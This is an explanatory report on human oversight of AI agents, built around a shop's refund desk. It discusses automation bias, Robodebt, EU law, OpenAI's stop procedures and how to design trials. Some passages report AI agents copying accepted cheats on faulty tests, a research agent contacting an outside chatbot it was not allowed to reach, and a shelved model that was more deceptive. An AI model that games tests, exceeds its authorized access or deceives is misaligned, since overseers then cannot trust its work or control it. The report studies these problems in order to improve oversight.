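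A warning worked much better if it came before the system accepted the cheat. Correcting the record afterwards helped somewhat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted.

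The experiments included no people, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Older research also finds that people break rules more often after seeing others do so, but a clerk who copies a shortcut may worry about her job or her customer. The results are most relevant where agents read each other's work. If one refund agent skips the serial number and the payment goes through, other agents may take this as permission to skip it too. The shop should therefore check more than whether the payment went through before marking a case as accepted. It could also remove rejected shortcuts from the record that agents read, though Vaid did not test this.

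### Signs that collective judgment is declining

Teams may stop disagreeing because they have learned the same facts or because they have copied the same source. Suppose the three teams' forecasts used to differ by 250 machines and now differ by 20. If the forecasts are also closer to actual sales, the teams have probably learned something. If the forecasts are as wrong as before, the teams are probably copying each other or the agent. Months of meetings without a recorded objection are another reason to check for copying.

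Identical mistakes in different units also suggest a common source. If three teams each got 5% of facts wrong independently, all three would be wrong about the same one only once in 8,000 facts. So if sales, the warehouse and finance all use the wrong delivery time, the shop should look for one outdated entry before retraining all three teams. Recording the source of each error, as well as the team that made it, would make such cases easier to find.

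Exceptions can also change a policy without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and an agent accepts one on day 31 because the customer was ill. The next agent treats day 31 as normal and accepts a return on day 32. After 30 such steps, the shop accepts returns up to day 60, although the written limit is still 30 days. An early sign is decision notes that cite earlier exceptions instead of the policy.

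Each month, the policy's owner can compare the returns the shop accepted with the written limit, and either change the limit or stop the exceptions. To stop them, she also has to deal with the exceptions the agents have already seen. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Restarting the refund agents may therefore remove much of the habit, provided the record they read no longer includes the old exceptions.

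## Assigning responsibility and the power to stop

The owner of the returns policy can keep a 30-day limit from drifting to 60 days only if she hears about exceptions, has time to look into them and can stop clerks and agents from granting them. If she lacks any of these, naming her as the owner mostly determines whom the shop will blame.

Suppose the refund agent refuses 100 claims a week and the shop requires the supervisor to sign every refusal. Reading a file properly takes ten minutes, so she would need almost 17 hours a week, but she has three. She can spend less than two minutes on each file, or read 18 properly and sign the other 82 unread. Either way, her signature will be on any refusal that turns out to be wrong. The shop could give her more time, or it could make her responsible for only the 18 she reads properly and have someone who can change the agent's instructions answer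 for the rest.

### Blaming the person nearest the failure

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an operator for an accident even though she had little control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it.

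One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had a few minutes to make sense of contradictory readings. They made serious mistakes, including pulling the nose up until the plane stalled. Elish argues that blaming pilot error obscures the role of automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control at the hardest moment. An AI agent that handles every easy refund and passes on only the strangest ones puts a clerk in a similar position, though with much less at stake.

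People can also shift responsibility onto the AI. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) describes an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group, in which 1,200 managers in human resources and finance reviewed identical documents. The researchers told each manager that the work came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee. Managers who thought they were reading an AI employee's work were 44% more likely to pass it on for another review instead of checking it themselves. Among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organization charts, the "employee" label reduced error detection by 16% compared with the "tool" label.

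Companies that list agents on their charts may differ from others in ways that affect the result. Still, changing a label is easy, so a shop has little reason to give its refund agent a job title. Wherever the agent's name appears, the shop should also name the person responsible for its work.

### When oversight is only a signature

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, partly because of automation bias. Second, the policies as a result legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm.

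Suppose 30% of the refusals made by the refund desk's agent are wrong. A policy that a person reviews every refusal may likewise reassure customers and managers, even though the supervisor has no time to read the files she signs. Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for the decision at all and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's case.

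The best reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw a risk score for each call. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores, and staff followed the tool's recommendations less often in those cases, even where departing from them required a supervisor's approval. Staff could look at other information about the family, which a clerk who sees only the agent's summary can't do. The study shows that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes in ordinary work, though one hotline doesn't refute Green's general argument.

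*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer needs enough power to change what the system does or what follows from it, enough access to the relevant facts, self-control, which tiredness can take away, and intentions that fit the role. A supervisor whose bonus depends on refusing claims could meet the first three conditions and still oversee refusals poorly.

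### Robodebt

Many people noticed the fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme, but most of them could not stop it. The scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a simple automated calculation rather than modern AI.

The scheme looked for welfare overpayments. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare agency. But benefits depended on income in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts her benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she would then have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates a debt of 13 ×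 A$450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

The agency had used averaging before, but staff had also checked the cases and had the legal power to demand records from employers. Under Robodebt, the agency told the recipient about the discrepancy and left her to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If she didn't reply or couldn't find them, the system used the average. The burden of proof had moved to people who often had neither the records nor the money to contest the result. Early letters left out the phone number of the team handling the reviews. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

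Warnings came before the scheme started and continued throughout:

| When | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal went to Cabinet without this advice |
| Early 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department about wrong debts | The scheme continued |
| From March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt | The department neither appealed nor applied his reasoning to other people |
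| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice found that averaging was not lawful | The department never had the draft completed |

Taylor had the information but no authority over the scheme. Carney could decide only individual appeals, and the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions like his, so other recipients couldn't easily use them. An organization can therefore have a working appeal process and learn nothing from it. Senior officials had the advice and the power to act on it, so giving them better information would not have been enough.

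The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In a later class action, the court said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from families of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, and that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects the findings against him. The Commission recommended that people affected by an automated decision have a clear way to seek review, and that independent experts be able to examine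 the rules and algorithms behind it.

### What European law requires

Two European Union laws bear directly on who must be able to intervene in a decision. The AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based on personal data. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them.

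| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers, the organizations that develop a high-risk system and put it on the market | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts |
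| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers, the organizations that use the system | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitoring; logs kept for at least six months | The same dates |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organization that decides why and how to process the personal data | No solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies | May 25, 2018 |

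Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that normal use creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The article doesn't mention time for oversight, but a supervisor with two minutes per file could reasonably argue that she lacks the "necessary support" it requires.

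The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates workers' performance or assigns tasks based on their behavior, but not agents that handle ordinary refunds. The shop could therefore come under the high-risk rules by using AI to rate the clerks who work with its refund agent, even if the agent itself falls outside them.

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person gives explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorizes the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. For most customers, a refused $340 refund probably isn't significant enough to fall under Article 22, but an automatic refusal of credit usually is.

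A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person nominally approves it. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender draws on strongly to accept or refuse a customer. This fits Green's concern, because it gives the algorithm's influence more weight than the presence of a person at the end.

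### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

AI developers face the same problem with higher stakes, because stopping a model can delay a product that earns a lot of money. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During staff use, the model can reach the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, so the review before that stage matters even though no customer is involved yet.

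OpenAI also wants written safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risk of an activity and are used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from the rewards its actions earn. It describes full safety cases as a goal the company is still working toward. Safety cases make it easier to assign responsibility than a bare approval does, because each claim is written down before anything goes wrong. If a claim turns out to be false, people can find out who made it and what evidence the reviewers accepted.

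Some of the rules on who decides are older. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

| Who | What they can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | Recommend release, more testing or stronger protections | Leadership can reject its recommendations |
| OpenAI's leadership | Make the final decision | It also has commercial reasons to release |
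| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Oversee these decisions and halt a release | It depends on what the company tells it |
| Any employee | Propose that OpenAI disclose an incident | If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides |

The board committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally requested a delay and often asked for more data before a final review. It is harder to judge how well the system works below the board. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

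In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. The decision is good evidence that a poor test result can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about borderline results, where leadership may overrule reviewers' objections without the public hearing of it.

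### Deciding to stop takes longer than stopping

During training on September 20, an OpenAI research agent sent questions to an outside chatbot it should not have been able to reach. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop until two and a half hours after that. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If people spent most of those two and a half hours working out what had happened and whether to stop, a faster switch would have saved little time.

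An organization can decide faster whether to stop an AI agent if it settles beforehand how much evidence a halt requires. Suppose a shop's agent pays 20 refund claims an hour at $150 each, and checking for a fault takes two and a half hours. If all 50 payments made in that time are wrong, letting the agent continue costs $7,500. Pausing it delays 50 customers, which costs the shop perhaps $5 each, or $250. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 250 / 7,500, or about 3%.

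With a threshold that low, any clerk should be able to stop the agent without permission. Restarting it should stay a manager's decision, because it requires judging whether the fault is gone. A clerk who stops the agent at a 3% chance of a fault will be wrong 97% of the time, so the shop has to promise not to count mistaken stops against her. The threshold would be much higher where stopping is itself dangerous, as in a hospital.

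### Three dismissed researchers

Promises of this kind are worth little if employees don't believe them. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

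The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the breach at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. In their open letter, the researchers said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

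OpenAI did not say publicly what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith. But colleagues have to guess too, and an employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably say less to an outside evaluator. An organization can reduce this risk by writing down what staff may share with evaluators, who clears doubtful material and how quickly. Someone outside the employee's chain of command should judge an alleged breach.

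Outside evaluators need access that doesn't depend on individual employees taking risks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organizations that will work inside the company. Its protocols include sections on resolving disputes, talking with employees and publishing results. Chief executive Sam Altman had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

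### A responsibility record for one decision

A normal organization chart shows only who reports to whom, so it wouldn't help a clerk who wants to stop the refund agent at night. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, nearly one in four leaders say their company formally lists AI agents on its chart, but listing an agent doesn't show what it can spend or who can switch it off.

Paul Cheek of MIT proposes a chart that would record which people and AI agents have access to which systems, who can spend from which budget and whom to consult on each project. It would change as the company adds or retires agents, or as agents build other agents. In *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like*, Stoller (2026) reports that Cheek has made a prototype but hasn't found a company that uses such a chart. Without evidence from a working example, it seems safer to start by mapping one decision that can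 harm someone than to map the whole company.

The record below covers refusals of refund claims. Because the supervisor is short of time, she handles only the 18 refusals a week that need judgment. The agent handles the other 82 on two grounds that software can check, and the head of operations, who controls the agent's instructions, answers for them. This arrangement also avoids two of Robodebt's faults, because the shop must prove its reason for refusing a claim and must check similar cases when an objection succeeds.

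| Entry | Refusing a refund for a faulty coffee machine |
|---|---|
| Owner | The refund supervisor for refusals that need judgment; the head of operations for those the agent makes alone |
| Information and time | The full file, including other faults in the batch; three hours a week for about 18 files |
| Permitted agents | Only the refund agent, which may refuse a claim if the return deadline has passed or the shop has already refunded the machine; it may not hand this work to another agent |
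| Spending limits | $200 per claim and $3,000 a week for any one batch |
| Access limits | It can read orders, photographs and the refund policy; it cannot open staff files or change the policy or its own limits |
| Who can stop it | Any clerk, at once and without permission; new claims then wait for a person |
| Who can restart it | The head of operations or a named deputy, after recording the cause |
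| Where staff can raise a concern | With the product safety manager, who does not report to the head of operations |
| What the customer receives | The fact and the rule behind the refusal, and the name and phone number of a person to contact |
| How she can contest it | By phone or message within 60 days; a clerk who had no part in the refusal answers within five working days |
| Who has to prove what | The shop has to show why the claim fails and can't ask for records it already holds |
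| If she is right | The shop pays, and the head of operations checks the past 90 days of refusals made for the same reason |

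## Testing whether the design works

Even a complete responsibility record doesn't show whether the refund desk makes better decisions than before. To find out, the shop has to compare the new design with the old one on similar claims over the same period.

If an organization introduces a new agent and new roles together, it won't know which caused an improvement. It can avoid this by comparing three groups: the old routine, the old roles with the new agent, and the new roles with the same agent. Shen and colleagues propose a similar test for vehicles in a chip factory. They would compare four versions, from the current control system to their full framework, using the same data, safety constraints and computing budget. One version would have the full framework's better predictions but not its links to production goals.

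### From a baseline to the first teams

The shop should start measuring before anyone uses the agent, because it can't reconstruct later how long decisions used to take. Alibaba did this when it tested an AI assistant that suggests replies for customer service workers. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the company collected data for four weeks when nobody had the assistant, then ran a four-week randomized trial with 5,940 new workers.

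Alibaba launched the assistant for everyone the day after the trial ended. It did the same after a 17-day trial in August 2024, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). That trial included 647 workers, some of whom supervised an AI agent's chats. Launching immediately removes the comparison group, and 17 days are too few to show whether people gradually supervise less carefully. The shop could keep a few teams on the old routine for several more months.

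After the baseline, the agent can process live claims in shadow mode, as AI Consult did at Penda. This can reveal faults that tests on old cases miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On images held back from its training data, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On new patients, whose treatment did not depend on its predictions, it scored 0.50 and flagged every kidney, mainly because the older images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. After the researchers converted the new files, the score rose to 0.84.

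Shadow mode can't show that a design is better. Shen and colleagues point out that shadow mode can measure how often a system's proposals are impossible or differ from current practice, but not whether they would improve production, because nobody carries them out. At the refund desk, it also can't show whether the clerk would notice the agent's mistakes. When the agent and the clerk disagree, someone who doesn't know who made each decision should judge which one was right.

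The shop should set a pass mark before it sees the results, since it can't rely on an accepted standard. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials of medical AI vary hugely and lack clear guidelines.

One or two teams can then use the new design on real claims. Volunteers are useful for finding practical problems, but they are probably keener than their colleagues, so their results are a poor basis for deciding whether everyone should use the design.

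### Why the shop should randomize teams

For a fair comparison, the shop should choose at random which teams switch first. Randomizing individual clerks would be simpler, but it can distort the result when clerks share context. Suppose clerks get 10% of claims wrong under the old routine and 6% under the new one. If half of each team uses the agent, those clerks add what it finds about a bad batch to the shared context, and colleagues still on the old routine read it. The colleagues' error rate may then fall to 8%, and the shop would measure an improvement of two percentage points instead of four.

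The comparison can also make the agent look better than it is. If clerks with the agent escalate more claims, colleagues without it wait longer for the same supervisor and look slower.

A trial can miss changes that a whole team has to make together. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly gave half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and meetings. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a habit they could change by themselves. Their time in meetings did not change significantly, but the median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot, so most teams had little reason to change how they held meetings. Even in the group of workers whose colleagues had the most access, an average of only 37% of those colleagues had it. Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that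 they may have missed effects on teams. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, the European trial with 42 teams, is a closer model for testing a shared context.

The disadvantage of randomizing teams is that claims from the same team are partly alike, because the team shares a supervisor and habits. If errors on two claims from the same team have a correlation of 0.01, then by the formula used for planners' forecasts, 500 claims from one team count as only about 83 independent ones. Ten teams on each side would then provide the equivalent of about 835 claims per side, a little more than the roughly 720 needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 10% to 6%. Adding teams helps more than running the trial longer, because at this correlation no team can count as more than 100 independent claims, however many it handles.

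A shop with a single refund desk could alternate between the two designs. Shen and colleagues suggest this for the factory vehicles, with a break between periods so that effects don't carry over. They reject randomizing each transport request because the vehicles share tracks and congestion. Alternating works well for an alert threshold, which the shop can change overnight, but badly for roles, because clerks will still remember what they learned the week before.

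### Six measures and what they hide

| Measure | How the shop can count it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome quality | Someone who doesn't know which design handled a claim judges a random sample | Costs to other teams, and harm that appears later |
| Time to decision | From the customer's first message to the final answer, for typical claims and for the slowest 5% | Quick wrong answers |
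| Escalations that needed a person | The share where the person changed the decision, added a fact or had authority the agent lacked | Claims the agent should have escalated but didn't |
| Errors among claims never escalated | An audit of a random sample | Rare, serious errors |
| Overrides | How often people override the agent, and how often they are right | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Performance without the AI | Accuracy and claims per hour during half a day with the agent switched off | Problems that appear only in a longer outage |

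Good results can also hide how much work people do to achieve them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases with one system and 29.6% with the other. For a desk with 1,000 requests a week, the difference is 96 reviews a week, or 16 hours at ten minutes each.

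The last measure matters most if the shop has cut staff. Suppose 200 claims arrive each day and the remaining clerks can handle 60 without the agent. A three-day outage then leaves a backlog of 420 claims.

### Auditing claims that no person saw

The limit that Li and Zhao use for undiscovered exceptions also works for audits. If the shop finds no errors in n randomly chosen unescalated claims, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

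An audit of 300 claims that finds no errors puts the error rate below about 1%. If 800 claims a week never reach a person, up to 8 of them could still be wrong. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the shop would need to audit about 3,000 claims and find no errors. At ten minutes per claim, the smaller audit takes 50 hours and the larger one takes 500.

If the shop finds one error in 300 claims, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. It can't draw another 300 and report only the clean sample. The limit also assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If she misses a fifth of them, a clean audit of 300 claims shows only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. Software should choose the claims, because a clerk might pick the tidy ones. The shop has to start the audit again after a major change to the agent or the products.

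Random audits often miss rare dangers. If one claim in 1,000 mentions an injury, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. The shop should search all claims for words such as "burn" and have a person read every match.

### Two explanations for few overrides

A supervisor may rarely override the agent because it works well, or because it works badly and she is paying little attention. In this example, she never overrides a correct recommendation.

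| | Good agent, attentive supervisor | Poor agent, inattentive supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations, of 1,000 | 10 | 90 |
| Share she catches | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 9 | 9 |
| Errors that reach customers | 1 | 81 |
| Planted errors she catches, of 20 | about 18 | about 2 |

The override rate is 0.9% in both columns, and every override is correct. To tell the columns apart, the shop can plant 20 recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many she catches. It can also estimate the agent's total errors by dividing the number of correct overrides by her catch rate, which gives 9 / 0.9 = 10 in one case and 9 / 0.1 = 90 in the other.

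This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the agent's real ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised coding agents whose work contained planted defects. One program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and a sensible test with cancelled charges would not have exposed this. Participants resolved 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Some ran a check that could have exposed the defect but still didn't resolve it. The shop should therefore record whether the supervisor opened the relevant evidence as well as whether she caught the error. If she never opens it, she may need more time, and if she opens it but misses the error, she may need training.

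*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate and regularly testing how many planted errors reviewers catch without AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the machine should not harm a reviewer's career when managers also measure how much work she gets through. The shop should remove planted errors before any money moves.

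### What JD.com tested

The strongest measured results that Shen and colleagues cite for their framework come from the retailer JD.com. *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* (Qi, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested AI that directly suggests how much stock to reorder, whereas JD.com's existing method first predicted demand and delivery times and then calculated an order from them.

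The 30-day field experiment in spring 2020 covered 61,430 orders for 9,308 products at 12 distribution centers. JD.com's marketing and retail staff volunteered products for the new method, so assignment was not random. The researchers matched these products with others that had similar demand and delivery times but stayed on the old method. The last column of the table also adjusts for differences between the two groups in the month before the experiment.

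| Cost | Reduction compared with matched products | Reduction after adjusting for earlier differences |
|---|---|---|
| Holding stock | 26.1% | 16% |
| Running out of stock | 51.7% | 51% |
| Total inventory cost | 40.4% | 37% |

The products on the new method had lower holding costs beforehand, which explains the large change in the first row. The other two results hardly change. The volunteers may also have managed their products better in ways the researchers didn't measure, and the experiment covered only tea sets and cooking ingredients. The experiment is good evidence that the method saved money, but its estimate of how much is less reliable.

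*JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that decides which products to keep in smaller local warehouses and how much of each to send there. JD.com now uses it across all eight of its regional centers. It saves about $6.13 million a year in holding and capital costs and has saved about $22.32 million in transfer costs. The share of orders that local warehouses can fill rose by 2.19 percentage points. The paper describes no comparison group, so other changes at JD.com may have contributed to these results. But in a test on two weeks of real orders, the best selection method raised this share from 58.3% to 60.5%, which makes the reported increase plausible.

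A separate test of the stock allocation method shows how looking only at a local measure can mislead a manager. Local warehouses met 58.59% of demand, up from 57.55% with the better of the two older methods on this measure, but lost sales across the region rose slightly, from 2.81% to 2.86%.

These results are evidence about inventory methods, not about a way of organizing people and AI. In the field experiment, the two groups of products differed in how JD.com calculated orders. Nobody compared different decision rights, escalation paths or review procedures. Shen and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say their complete framework still needs causal validation, but they also describe the JD.com record as "a foundational existence proof". The savings show that better ordering methods can work in a large company. To test the organizational design, JD.com would have to give the same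 method to teams with different decision rights.

### When to narrow the agent's authority

The shop should decide before the trial which results would make it change course, because managers who have invested in a new design will be tempted to explain bad results away. The limits below are examples for the refund desk.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The audit can't rule out an error rate above 2% | Lower the agent's payment limit until a new audit can |
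| Errors cluster in one type of claim, such as secondhand machines | Send that type to a person |
| The agent fails to escalate an injury | Stop it from handling safety claims immediately, without waiting for more cases |
| The supervisor catches fewer than half of the planted errors | Treat her approvals as unreviewed, and let the agent make only decisions that would be safe without her |
| Clerks can't handle urgent claims without the agent | Return some claims to them every week |
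| Teams with the agent and the old roles do best | Keep the agent and restore the old roles |
| The old routine is as accurate and costs less, including reviews | Restore it |

Narrowing the agent's authority makes sense when the shop can identify which claims go wrong. If errors appear throughout the claims, or the shop can't measure them, restoring the old routine is safer. A bad result on one measure may be due to chance, so the shop can repeat a borderline test unless customers are at risk of serious harm.

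The shop will find few examples to copy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice. The shop can return to its old routine only while people can still run it, so it should keep its written procedures and enough experienced clerks until the trial is over, even if the first month goes well.
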